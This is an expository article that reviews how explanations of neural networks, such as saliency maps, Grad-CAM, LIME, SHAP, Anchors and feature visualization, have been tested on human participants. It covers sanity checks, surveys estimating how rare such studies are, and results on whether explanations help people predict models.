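# How studies with human participants judge explanations of neural networks: helpfulness, trust and intermediate features

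## Background: explaining a network and testing explanations on people

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "dog", through millions of arithmetic steps. A training procedure sets the numbers in those steps from examples, and someone who reads all of them still can't tell why the network labelled a particular photograph "dog". Explanation methods are meant to help by presenting part of the computation in a form a person can understand, such as a heatmap laid over the photograph or a short list of words. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) defines interpretability as the "ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human", and later surveys repeat the phrase. Although this definition refers to humans, researchers have tested only a small share of explanation methods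 on people.

### One photograph, two questions

*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) examines the inner workings of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also known as Inception V1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. One of its examples is a picture of a Labrador retriever. The network's input is three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, and its output is a probability for each class. The hidden layers are between the input and the output, and each computes new numbers from those of the layer before.

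In a convolutional network such as GoogLeNet, a layer applies the same set of detectors at every position in the image. The result is a three-dimensional block of numbers, with two dimensions for position and one for the detector. Each number is an activation, which is high where the detector matches the image and low or zero where it does not. One cell of the block is a neuron. One detector's activations across all positions form a channel, or feature map. "Unit" is the general word for any of these.

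Detectors in early layers respond to edges, and those in later layers to more complicated shapes and parts of objects. GoogLeNet has several detectors for floppy ears, each responding to a slightly different droop or length. On the Labrador photograph, one of these detectors activates strongly at the ear, which raises the score for "Labrador retriever". The article approximates this effect by multiplying the detector's activation by the rate at which the class score rises with that activation.

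A person could now ask why the network output "Labrador retriever" for this photograph. This question is about a final decision on a single input, and the answer might point to the ear, the muzzle or, in a bad network, the lawn. The person could also ask what the floppy-ear unit responds to. This question is about a component, and its answer has to hold for every image, including images without a dog. Answering one question does not answer the other. A heatmap that highlights the ear adds together all the detectors at that spot, so it does not show which of them mattered or what else would activate them. Knowing that a unit responds to ears is not enough to tell whether it affected this decision.

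It can also be hard to tell what a unit detects. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an earlier article on the same network, reports that unit 143 in layer mixed4a responds mostly to fur texture. One artificial image that strongly activates the unit shows eyes and downward curves, which suggests a detector for the tops of dogs' heads. But in a set of further images, generated to differ from one another, some have no eyes and one has upward curves. One of the real photographs that activate the unit shows a spoon whose colour and texture resemble dog fur. Another unit, in a later layer, responds to cats, foxes and the bodies of cars, and there may be no single word for what it detects.

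### The methods that recur

Most explanation methods address the decision. A saliency map is a heatmap that marks the pixels with the most influence on the output class. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, draws a coarser heatmap for one class at a time. It takes the feature maps A^k of the last convolutional layer, weights each by how strongly the score for class c depends on it (the gradient, averaged over positions), and keeps only the positive part of the sum:

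L^c = ReLU( Σ_k α_k^c A^k )

For a photograph of a cat and a dog, Grad-CAM gives one map for "tiger cat", which covers the cat, and another for "boxer", which covers the dog. The method uses activations from inside the network, but it still explains the network's output.

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many altered copies of one input, with words deleted or patches of the image greyed out, and records the model's output for each. It then fits a small linear model to the results, with copies closer to the original counting for more. The weights of that small model are the explanation. When Google's Inception network gave "electric guitar" as its top class for a picture of an acoustic one, LIME highlighted the fretboard.

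*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives each input feature a number for one prediction. The number is a Shapley value, a quantity from cooperative game theory. It is the change in the model's expected output when the feature's value becomes known, averaged over all the orders in which the features could become known. The values add up to the difference between the model's output for this input and its average output.

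In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), who had earlier invented LIME, replace LIME's feature weights with a rule, a set of conditions that is enough, with high probability, to produce the same prediction for similar inputs. Prototype methods compare an input with known cases. The network in *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) scores patches of a new image for their similarity to patches from its training images and classifies the image by those scores. For a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow, the best match to a stored clay-colored sparrow's head scored 3.954, and the best match to a Brewer's sparrow's head scored 1.447. The explanation is part of this network's computation, whereas LIME, SHAP and Anchors approximate a finished model from outside.

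Two methods show what a unit responds to. Feature visualization starts from random noise and adjusts the image step by step to increase the unit's activation. Without constraints, this produces fine-grained noise, so researchers add constraints that make the image look more natural. The second method searches a dataset for the real images that activate the unit most, called its natural exemplars. *Feature Visualization* gives a reason to prefer the synthetic image. A photograph that activates a dog-fur unit also contains a dog, a lawn and perhaps a leash, while optimisation separates the cause of the activation from things that merely accompany it. The article acknowledges, however, that real images show more variety. For language models, the exemplars are passages of text, and researchers are often explaining a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations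 as a few active features out of many.

### Why looks are not enough

Researchers long chose among saliency methods partly by eye. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can be badly misleading. The study replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, until nothing the network had learned was left. A map that explains what the network learned should degrade as this happens. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change. Guided Backprop, a popular method that produces crisp outlines, gave nearly the same picture throughout, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which combines it with Grad-CAM. Maps from two other methods still showed the shape of the bird in the test photograph after several blocks of layers had been randomized.

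In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so the network could only memorise them and did no better than guessing on new images. Some maps for a handwritten zero still traced the zero. They compared the failing methods to an edge detector, a simple filter that uses no model or training data but produces much the same output. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two of the tested methods as fully passing. Researchers still run the check. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to the maps of its own model.

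Such a heatmap can mislead viewers because they supply the knowledge that makes it convincing. They know that a bird's outline is a good reason to call something a bird, so when they see the outline in the heatmap, they assume the network used the same reason.

The randomisation check needs no participants, but studies with people are still useful because people can learn nothing from an explanation even when it is accurate. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a linear model's prediction, nobody will understand the prediction by reading the weights, however correct they are. Asking people what they think of an explanation is not enough either. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) collected quality ratings alongside a test of understanding, and the ratings did not predict which explanations helped.

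Explanations sometimes teach people something true. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier learned to detect snow. Participants first saw ten of its predictions, eight of them correct, and 10 out of 27 said they trusted it. After they saw LIME's explanations, 3 out of 27 did. The number who mentioned snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25. I think this rise is more informative than the drop in trust, because trust could drop from general unease, while naming the snow requires having learned what the classifier does.

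### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that much of the field relied on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it", and they sorted alternative ways to evaluate explanations into three levels.

Application-grounded evaluation tests an explanation in the real task, with the people who normally do it. If a system is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors make diagnoses with it and the researcher counts the errors. A system that gives homework hints would be judged by students' later marks. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding comparison with how much an explanation written by another human would have helped. Such studies take a great deal of time and expert labour, and Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2021), in *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP*, report that researchers on language models rarely run them.

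Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations on people but gives them a simplified task. For example, lay participants might look at an explanation for a few seconds and then predict what the model will do. A researcher could learn something about explanations under time pressure this way without needing doctors to take part. Lay participants are cheaper and easier to find, and the experimenter can control the difficulty of the task. However, success on the simple task may not carry over to the real one.

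Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no human participants. It uses a formula as a proxy for quality, such as the number of features an explanation mentions (fewer is better) or the depth of a decision tree. Madsen and colleagues also include measures of how accurately an explanation describes the model, so the randomisation check counts as an example. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider a formula most appropriate after human experiments have validated the kind of model it applies to. Otherwise, a researcher could make explanations sparser without learning whether people understand them better.

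### Simulation, forced choice and baselines

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed three tasks for the human-grounded level. In one, forward simulation, a person receives an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. The correct answer is whatever the model outputs, even when the model is wrong. For example, if the model classifies a glowing film review as negative, the participant should answer "negative".

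In counterfactual simulation, a participant sees an input, the model's output and an explanation. In the original version, the participant then says what would need to change for the model to give a different output, such as what would turn a rejected loan application into an accepted one. In Hase and Bansal's version, the experimenters edit the input and the participant predicts the new output. This is easier to run at scale than collecting people's own edits. Hase and Bansal kept the old name, so readers have to check which version a study used.

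The third task is binary forced choice, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. It is easy to confuse with the two-alternative forced choice of experimental psychology, where one option is correct. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better Than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), whose appendix tabulates earlier human studies, used the psychologists' version to apply forward simulation to units inside the network. Participants looked at reference images for a unit, then at two new photographs, and chose the one that activates the unit strongly. The network's activations determine the correct choice. A vote between two explanations has no such check, so Guided Backprop might well win one.

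With two options, a participant who understands nothing still gets 50% correct on average, which is the chance level. Scores from small samples can be far from this average. Someone who answers 20 trials by tossing a coin will get 14 or more right about once in 17 attempts. Even a score reliably above chance doesn't show that an explanation helped, because people also use what they already know. In Hase and Bansal's study, participants predicted whether a model would put a person's income above $50,000. They were right about 71% of the time before they saw any explanation, so a score of 71% with explanations would have been no improvement.

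Studies therefore need a baseline condition, a comparison group or phase that lacks the explanation under test. Hase and Bansal gave participants the same examples first without explanations and then with them, and measured the change. They also kept the explained examples separate from the test items, because a LIME explanation shows the model's predicted probability, which would reveal the answer. Borowski and colleagues had one condition with no reference images, where participants stayed close to chance, and another with natural exemplars in place of synthetic images. They could therefore test whether feature visualizations help at all, and whether they help enough to justify making them instead of searching a dataset for natural images. Other studies use a random explanation as the baseline, or the model's prediction alone. As Borowski and colleagues point out, there is no absolute measure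 of how good an explanation method is, so each study compares methods against its own baseline. An improvement of ten percentage points over no explanation is therefore a very different result from the same improvement over a strong rival method, even on the same task.

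## The 2021 comparison of human studies and how rare such studies are

Borowski and colleagues presented their experiment on hidden units at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2021. An appendix to their paper compares the experiment with fourteen earlier studies that tested explanations on people. It lists whether each study looked at intermediate features, meaning what a unit responds to before the network reaches its final output. It also lists each study's explanation methods, dataset, task, participants and collected data, along with its findings on whether the explanations helped and on confidence or trust.

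### Fifteen studies side by side

The table below condenses theirs and names each study by its authors. Among the methods listed, LRP (layer-wise relevance propagation), SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM++ and Extremal Perturbations produce heatmaps. Ex-Matchina shows similar training examples. SP-LIME and MAME combine explanations of single predictions into an explanation of the whole model. Ridge and lasso are forms of linear regression. "Baseline" marks the conditions that Borowski and colleagues treat as the comparison group.

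| Study | Intermediate features? | Methods | Helpful? | Confidence or trust | Data | Task | Participants | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borowski and colleagues | yes | feature visualization; baselines: natural exemplars, none | yes | ratings vary widely | photographs | pick the image that activates a unit | lay, expert | decision, confidence, time, follow-up |
| Biessmann and Refiano, 2019 | no | LRP, Guided Backprop; baseline: plain gradient | yes | highest for Guided Backprop | faces | two-way classification | lay | decision, confidence, time |
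| Chu and colleagues, 2020 | no | prediction with gradients; baselines: prediction, nothing | no | faulty explanations do not lower trust | faces | estimate age | lay | decision, trust, time, follow-up |
| Shen and Huang, 2020 | no | Extremal Perturbations, Grad-CAM, SmoothGrad; baseline: none | no | – | photographs | identify model errors | lay | decision |
| Jeyakumar and colleagues, 2020 | no | LIME, Anchors, SHAP, saliency maps, Grad-CAM++, Ex-Matchina | unclear | – | images, text, audio, heart signals | prefer one of two explanations | lay | decision |
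| Alqaraawi and colleagues, 2020 | no | LRP, classification scores; baseline: none | yes | similar in all conditions | photographs | classification | technical background | decision, confidence, free answers |
| Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2017 | no | prediction confidence, attention maps, Grad-CAM; baseline: none | no | – | questions about images | identify model errors, regression | lay | decision |
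| Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019 | no | LIME, custom method; baselines: random, none | yes | people trust their own judgement, with one exception | book categories, film reviews | nine-way and two-way classification | lay | decision, time, trust |
| Hase and Bansal, 2020 | no | LIME, Anchors, prototypes, decision boundary, all combined | partly | ratings do not predict performance | film reviews, income | two-way classification | expert | decision, helpfulness ratings |
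| Kumarakulasinghe and colleagues, 2020 | no | LIME | yes | fairly high trust and reliance | patient data | two-way classification | expert | decision, feature ranking, satisfaction |
| Ribeiro and colleagues, 2018 | no | LIME, Anchors; baseline: none | yes | high for Anchors, low otherwise | income, reoffending | two-way classification, questions about images | expert | decision, time, confidence |
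| Alufaisan and colleagues, 2020 | no | prediction with Anchors; baselines: prediction, nothing | partly | no increase | reoffending, income | two-way classification | lay | decision, confidence, time |
| Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2020 | no | MAME, SP-LIME, Two Step | unclear | adjusting MAME raised trust | credit, pump failures | two-way classification | lay, expert | decision |
| Dieber and Kirrane, 2020 | no | LIME | partly | – | weather | interview | lay, expert | how interpretable LIME's output is |
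| Dinu and colleagues, 2020 | no | SHAP, ridge, lasso; baseline: random | partly | no statement | rental prices | interview | lay | choice of better model, confidence |

None of the fourteen earlier studies looked at intermediate features. Borowski and colleagues recorded whether the explanations were helpful as "yes" for five studies, "no" for three, "partly" for four and "unclear" for two. The tally mostly describes one year's work on a few popular methods, since ten of the studies date from 2020 and seven tested LIME or its variant SP-LIME.

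### What the codes leave out

The three studies with a "no" did not all find the same thing. In their main text, Borowski and colleagues cite Chu's study as an example of inconclusive results, where the explanations made no clear difference, and Shen and Huang's as an example of negative effects, where people did worse with the explanations. The table doesn't show which kind of "no" applies to Chandrasekaran's study.

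Borowski and colleagues call both Chu's and Alufaisan's studies inconclusive in their main text, but in their table Chu's has a "no" and Alufaisan's has a "partly". If Chu's study also had a "partly", the tally would be five yes, two no, five partly and two unclear. They write that positive results in the literature "slightly outweigh" inconclusive or negative ones. This is hard to reconcile with either version of the tally, since seven of the fourteen studies have a "no" or a "partly" and only five have a "yes".

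The studies marked "yes" differ in what they compared. Ribeiro and colleagues compared Anchors with no explanation. Biessmann and Refiano compared their heatmaps only with a plain gradient map, which is itself an explanation. For Kumarakulasinghe's study, the table lists LIME and no comparison group. Borowski and colleagues marked Ramamurthy's study "unclear" because it only compared methods with one another and had no absolute measure of interpretability. It is not obvious why Kumarakulasinghe's study of a single method got a "yes" by the same standard. The "yes" may reflect what participants thought of LIME, since the study included a satisfaction questionnaire.

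The entry for Dinu's study lists the task as "interview", but the rest of the entry looks like a choice experiment. Participants chose which model would perform better in practice and gave their confidence, and the baseline was a random explanation. "Interview" fits the row above much better, where Dieber and Kirrane asked people how interpretable they found LIME's output, so it may be a copying error.

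The meaning of "expert" also varies between studies. Borowski and colleagues counted people as experts in their own experiment if they knew feature visualization or at least convolutional networks. In a study that uses patient data, the relevant expertise could well be medical. Alqaraawi's participants had a technical background, which is neither lay nor expert in the table. Readers therefore can't use this column to tell whether experts get more from explanations than other people do. Borowski and colleagues did compare experts with lay participants in their own experiment, and found no significant difference.

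### Earlier studies of hidden units

These coding problems don't affect the column on intermediate features. A bigger problem for that column is that Borowski and colleagues describe no search procedure or inclusion rule for the fourteen studies in the table. By contrast, Vilone and Longo (2020), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, searched Google Scholar for three fixed phrases, kept the relevant peer-reviewed papers from the first ten pages of results, and then followed the reference lists until they found nothing new. Other people can repeat this search and see what it misses.

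At least three earlier papers had asked people about hidden units. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, hired online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each unit, workers saw the 60 image segments that activated it most strongly, named what the segments had in common and marked those that did not fit. For about 60% of the units in each layer, at least 75% of the segments fitted the name the worker gave.

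*Network Dissection* (2017) presents a method that labels each unit automatically by comparing the places where the unit is active with a large set of images in which people have marked objects, parts, materials and colours. For each unit that people had already been able to describe, raters saw 15 highlighted image patches and judged whether the label described most of them. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of the labels that people had written. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%.

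The third paper, from July 2020, is closest to Borowski's own subject. In *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, Gale, Martin and colleagues generated 100 synthetic images for each of 2,304 hidden units in AlexNet, an early image classifier, and for nearly all of its 1,000 output units. They showed panels of these images to 333 volunteers, who said whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. The volunteers said "yes" 71.2% of the time for output units, but only 21.7% of the time for units in the last convolutional layer. At least 80% of viewers saw a shared object in the images for 59.3% of output units and for 4.3% of those convolutional units.

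There may be more such papers. *Network Dissection* also provided the tool for *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018), in which experts interpreted units of a network that classifies breast scans. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (2019) is a borderline case. It asked 30 people to pick the odd one out of six images, to test groups of image segments that an algorithm had discovered using a network.

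Borowski and colleagues cite two of these papers, Zhou's study and *Network Dissection*, in their introduction as support for the view that features inside networks are meaningful. They don't explain why they left both out of the table, but it may be because the human part was a small check within a larger project. Their statement that only decision-level methods had undergone quantitative evaluation is too strong. Their narrower claim, that they were the first to test how well people can predict the activations of hidden units, fits the record better. In the earlier studies, people named what they saw or judged somebody else's name for it, without having to predict anything.

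### Two estimates, 22% and 0.7%

Two reviews have estimated how much of the wider literature on explanations involves people, and their answers differ by a factor of about thirty.

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020. They found 606 with words such as "explainable" or "interpretation", and 312 of these introduced an explanation method. They read the main text of those 312 and found a user study in 22%, or about 69 papers. Of the papers with a user study, 23%, or about 16, recruited domain experts. A third of the 312 offered only anecdotal evidence, usually a few examples that look convincing. The share with a user study stayed at around 20% a year, while the share with some quantitative evaluation rose slightly.

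Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) worked at a much larger scale in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They searched Scopus, a database of research papers, for titles and abstracts that contain "XAI" or that have a word such as "explainable" or "transparent" next to "AI" or "machine learning". They found 18,254 papers. A second search kept only the 253 that also have "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". Three people scored each of these papers. They excluded 16 as off topic and found a human evaluation in 128 of the remaining 237. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

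This calculation counts all 18,001 papers outside the second search as having no human evaluation, although Suh and colleagues never read them. Their search terms do not include "user study" or "participants", so an abstract that reports "a user study with 40 participants" would not match unless it also contained one of the listed phrases. For example, the abstract of Borowski's paper describes an experiment on people throughout, yet it appears to match neither search, so the paper would be missing from both the 128 and the 18,254.

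Suh and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria are imprecise, but argue that even if the true number of validated papers were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%. This is a fair defence of the claim that human tests are uncommon, though 7% is still far below Nauta's 22%.

The rest of the gap could come from differences in which papers each review included in its total. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduce a new explanation method, and researchers who propose a method have an obvious reason to test it on people. The Scopus search also picks up papers that only apply an existing method, such as a chemistry paper that uses SHAP on a model of reaction yields and mentions explainable AI in its abstract. Suh and colleagues accept that work aimed at scientific discovery may not need a human evaluation, but they assume such work is a small minority of the 18,254 papers.

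The published figures do not show how much of the gap is due to the filter and how much to the denominator. Reading a random sample of 300 of the 18,001 unread papers would give the share that contain a human evaluation to within about five percentage points. Until somebody does this, Nauta's figure is the better guide to how often the inventors of a method test it on people, because the reviewers read the papers. That figure could still be a little low, because the reviewers did not read appendices and their twelve conferences do not include CHI, the main human-computer interaction conference, where one would expect more user studies.

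Both reviews counted papers with any human evaluation, which is a low bar. Suh and colleagues report that 13 of their 128 papers do not give the number of participants. In many evaluations, researchers asked people whether they thought the method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse alternative, such as an explanation with grammatical errors.

### A small survey and its retellings

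An older and much smaller survey found a figure closer to Nauta's. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017), in *Explainable AI*, looked at 23 articles on the reading list of a workshop on explainable AI. They excluded a survey of psychology research and judged 17 of the others to be on topic. Three of the 17 were position papers or reviews with nothing to evaluate. Of the remaining 14, four (29%), including the paper that introduced LIME, used data from human behavioural studies. A sample of 14 is too small for a precise estimate, and Miller and colleagues described the exercise as merely illustrative.

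Later papers have made this survey's findings sound worse than they were. Suh and colleagues describe the 23 articles as papers published at the workshop and report that none included any empirical testing, but Miller's appendix shows otherwise. The mistake may come from Miller and colleagues' statement that researchers were not undertaking "serious human behavioural experiments". *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) makes a similar error when it reports that none of the papers drew on social science research about explanation. Miller and colleagues had found a few that did. Both errors support the later papers' arguments, which is a good reason to check such figures at their source.

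### No count of studies on intermediate features

Neither Nauta nor Suh reports how many human studies examined what happens inside a model. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) has the closest thing to a count. Starting from an existing survey, it collected 32 papers that measured people's understanding with numbers. Every measure concerned the output and tested one of three things: whether people could give the right answer to the task, predict the model's answer, or tell when the model was wrong. Chen and colleagues say they know of no other kind of quantitative behavioural measure.

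The main text of Chen and colleagues' survey names only four of Borowski's fourteen studies, so the survey is close to an independent check, and it gives the same result. It has a similar gap, though, because it covers how people make decisions with the help of AI and so is unlikely to include studies in which people judge what a hidden unit responds to.

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) counted 19 studies that evaluated explanations of individual units. Six of these used crowd workers, and all six were about image models. The others used labelled datasets or a second model instead of human judges. The six include Zhou's study and *Network Dissection*, but the list in the main text is incomplete because it omits Gale's and Borowski's studies. At best, it shows that some human studies on hidden units existed before 2020 and that there were still few in 2025.

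### Why most studies stop at the output

No one seems to have investigated why so few human studies examine a network's hidden units. Researchers have given reasons for explaining outputs and for avoiding human studies altogether, but it is mostly inference that these reasons also explain the neglect of hidden units.

The simplest explanation for the focus on outputs is that researchers test the methods that exist, and Nauta and colleagues found that most of these explain single predictions. This leaves open why inventors of methods prefer to explain outputs.

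Part of the reason is legal. Vilone and Longo read Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, as giving people a right to an explanation when a model's automatic decision affects them. Someone whose loan application was rejected by a bank's model wants to know why, and a description of one hidden unit would not help them. The people Chen and colleagues expect to use explanations have similar interests. Doctors and judges want to make correct decisions, defendants and loan applicants want to find errors they can appeal against, and auditors want to know whether the model's decisions comply with the law. The sources state these motives directly, but it is an inference that the motives also influence what researchers choose to test.

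Such studies may also be rare because the people who study hidden units and the people who know how to run experiments on humans work in different fields. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) argues that several communities with different aims use the word "explainable" in their own ways. *Explaining Explanations in AI* describes a wide gap between machine learning and the fields that have long studied explanation, such as philosophy, law and cognitive science. Miller and colleagues complain that AI researchers build explanations for themselves. A researcher who plans to be the only user of a tool for inspecting units may see little need for participants. None of these papers applies the argument to hidden units, but researchers' affiliations partly fit it. Four of Gale's five authors worked in a school of psychology, and one of Borowski's senior authors later moved to an institute of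 psychology. However, Zhou and colleagues worked in a computer science laboratory and recruited crowd workers as early as 2014.

Researchers cite cost as a reason why human studies of units in particular are rare, since a network has thousands of units. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking one explanation of one unit against a whole image dataset with three raters would cost about $600. But cheaper designs exist. Gale's study covered more than 2,000 hidden units with five or six viewers for each panel of images. Cost therefore better explains why the tasks in these studies are simple than why there are so few studies.

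The last reason is that experimenters have no recorded answer to check when participants say what a unit means, as they do when participants predict a model's output. Oikarinen and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on how to evaluate explanations of units, and Gale's study shows that two reasonable measures can give very different results. Of the 60 images that most strongly activate one unit in AlexNet, 59 show monarch butterflies, which suggests that the unit is a butterfly detector. But the dataset contains 1,241 correctly classified monarch butterflies, so 95% of them fall outside the unit's top 60, and 72 of them do not activate it at all. If a participant calls this unit "monarch butterfly", it is unclear whether to mark the answer as correct.

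This difficulty may have put researchers off, though that is an inference, and it affects only studies that ask participants for a name. Borowski and colleagues avoided it by asking participants for a prediction, which they could score without deciding what the unit means.

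## Helpfulness measured by how well people predict the model

If an explanation helps someone understand a model, that person should get better at predicting what the model will do. Researchers have tested decision-level explanations this way since at least 2017. Most tests have found small gains or none, and the few large gains depend heavily on how the test worked.

### Practice helped, heatmaps did not

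Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *It Takes Two to Tango*, tested a model that answered questions about photographs by choosing from 1,000 possible answers. The model had regular quirks. For example, when asked for the colour of the grass in a picture without grass, it tended to name one of the picture's dominant colours. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a photograph and a question and predicted either whether the model would answer correctly (failure prediction) or its exact answer (knowledge prediction). Each worker had a single question, such as "Is it raining?", with 50 photographs for practice and 50 for the test.

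After each practice trial, some workers saw what the model had done, and this feedback made their predictions much more accurate. In failure prediction, they scored about 76% on the test, against 63% for workers without feedback and 58% for always predicting success. In knowledge prediction, feedback raised accuracy from 21% to 51%. Always choosing the model's most common answer to each question would have scored 31%, so the workers had also learned how its answers depended on the photograph.

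Other workers received the same feedback plus an explanation. The explanation was a bar chart of the model's confidence in its top five answers (with the answers hidden), a map of the image regions and words the model weighted most, or a Grad-CAM heatmap. None produced a significant gain, and knowledge prediction was slightly worse with them. Borowski and colleagues' "no" for this study therefore means that the explanations made no clear difference. While piloting the tasks, the researchers had noticed that it was easy to see nonexistent patterns in the explanations.

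In *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) gave some workers explanations without feedback, in case the feedback had left nothing for the explanations to add. They still found no significant difference. But the groups were small. In the 2017 experiment, only 14 workers saw each kind of explanation on each task, so that experiment could easily have missed a gain of a few points.

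The bar chart may also have contained too little information to learn from. Chandrasekaran and colleagues trained a small network to predict the model's failures from the top five confidences alone, and it was right 61% of the time. A network given the model's confidence in all 1,000 answers was right 81% of the time.

### Answering only when sure

Ribeiro and colleagues reported a much more positive result for Anchors in 2018. Their 26 participants, students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course, predicted the outputs of three models. One model predicted people's incomes, one predicted whether released prisoners would be rearrested, and one answered questions about two photographs. For the income and rearrest models, the students first browsed ten predictions without explanations and predicted the output for ten new cases. They then predicted ten more after seeing one explanation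 and another ten after seeing two.

Students were told to answer only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Precision is the share of a student's answers that were right, and coverage is the share of cases the student answered. Their product is approximately the share of all cases that students predicted correctly. The table shows all three as percentages, with no explanation and after one explanation.

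| Task | No explanation | LIME | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 55 / 80 / 44 | 68 / 89 / 61 | 100 / 43 / 43 |
| Rearrest | 83 / 64 / 53 | 98 / 55 / 54 | 98 / 25 / 24 |
| Photograph 1 | 62 / 40 / 24 | 58 / 72 / 41 | 93 / 32 / 30 |
| Photograph 2 | 68 / 31 / 21 | 76 / 54 / 41 | 99 / 27 / 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues emphasised precision, which was extremely high with Anchors. Students also answered faster with Anchors, taking 13 seconds per income prediction compared with about 29 with LIME. But the product of precision and coverage was higher with LIME on all four tasks. On the rearrest task, students with Anchors made fewer than half as many correct predictions as students with no explanation. An anchor is a rule with explicit conditions, so students could tell when it did not apply, and they sensibly made no prediction in those cases. High precision matters to someone who must avoid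 wrong predictions, but it is weaker evidence that the students understood the model, since after one anchor they had no confident answer for most cases.

### Counting seconds as well as answers

Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, argued that people who understand a decision intuitively should reproduce it quickly as well as accurately. They combined the two in an information transfer rate:

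ITR = I(human answers; model predictions) / t

Here t is the average response time in seconds, and I is the mutual information, the number of bits that a person's answer reveals about the model's prediction. Suppose that there are two equally common answers and that people err equally often in both directions. If they agree with the model in a share p of cases, then

I = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

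I is 1 bit for perfect agreement and 0 for coin-tossing. With 90% agreement, I is 0.531 bits, and at 10 seconds per answer the rate is about 0.053 bits per second. With 75% agreement, I is 0.189 bits, and at 15 seconds per answer the rate is about 0.013 bits per second, about a quarter of the first rate, although agreement is only 15 points lower.

In the experiment, Mechanical Turk workers sorted book descriptions into nine categories or labelled film reviews as positive or negative. They saw either plain text or text with three highlighted words. LIME chose the words in one condition, and COVAR, a simpler method, chose them in another. COVAR picks words whose presence varies most closely with the model's predictions across many texts. In the table below, accuracy is agreement with the true label, while the transfer rate is based on agreement with the model.

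| Task and highlights | Accuracy | Seconds | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Books, none | 61.7% | 8.67 | 0.156 |
| Books, LIME | 64.5% | 8.10 | 0.179 |
| Books, COVAR | 65.9% | 8.12 | 0.189 |
| Reviews, none | 78.0% | 8.91 | 0.020 |
| Reviews, LIME | 81.7% | 7.18 | 0.045 |
| Reviews, COVAR | 84.5% | 6.66 | 0.072 |

COVAR did best on both tasks and took about a fiftieth of LIME's computing time. On the book task, random highlights lowered the rate by 4.5% compared with plain text, so highlighting alone did not cause COVAR's better results.

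The rate can make modest changes look dramatic. Schmidt and Biessmann report that explanations more than doubled productivity, measured as the rate calculated with true labels, which rose from 0.028 to 0.060 bits per second on the reviews. Workers got 84.5% of the labels right instead of 78.0% and saved about two seconds per review. Measuring in bits also does not make different tasks comparable, although the researchers hoped it would. An answer with nine options can carry up to 3.17 bits and an answer with two options only 1, so the book task has far higher rates despite its lower accuracy.

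A bigger problem is that the workers were trying to find the correct label, not predict a model, and did not know that a model existed. The highlights were on the text they had to label, so if the highlighted word in a review was "hilarious", a worker could choose "positive" immediately without learning anything about the model. The result is good evidence that highlights speed up labelling, but much weaker evidence that they help people understand a model. It also concerns a linear model that counts words, not a neural network.

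In *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) applied the idea to a neural network that classifies facial expressions. They ranked each photograph's pixels by importance using a plain gradient map, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) or Guided Backprop, and hid all but the top-ranked pixels. The 62 participants then said whether the face was angry or happy as the visible share grew from 5% to 60%. With 60% visible, every participant answered correctly. At around 15%, the methods differed clearly, with Guided Backprop best, LRP next and the plain gradient worst.

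Participants again had to find the true answer, which often differed from the network's because the network was right on only about 60% of these photographs. High accuracy among participants therefore shows that the visible pixels preserved a recognisable face. Guided Backprop would do well on such a test even if it revealed nothing about the network. Adebayo and colleagues had found that it draws nearly the same crisp outlines when the network's weights are randomised, and people can recognise a smile from its outlines.

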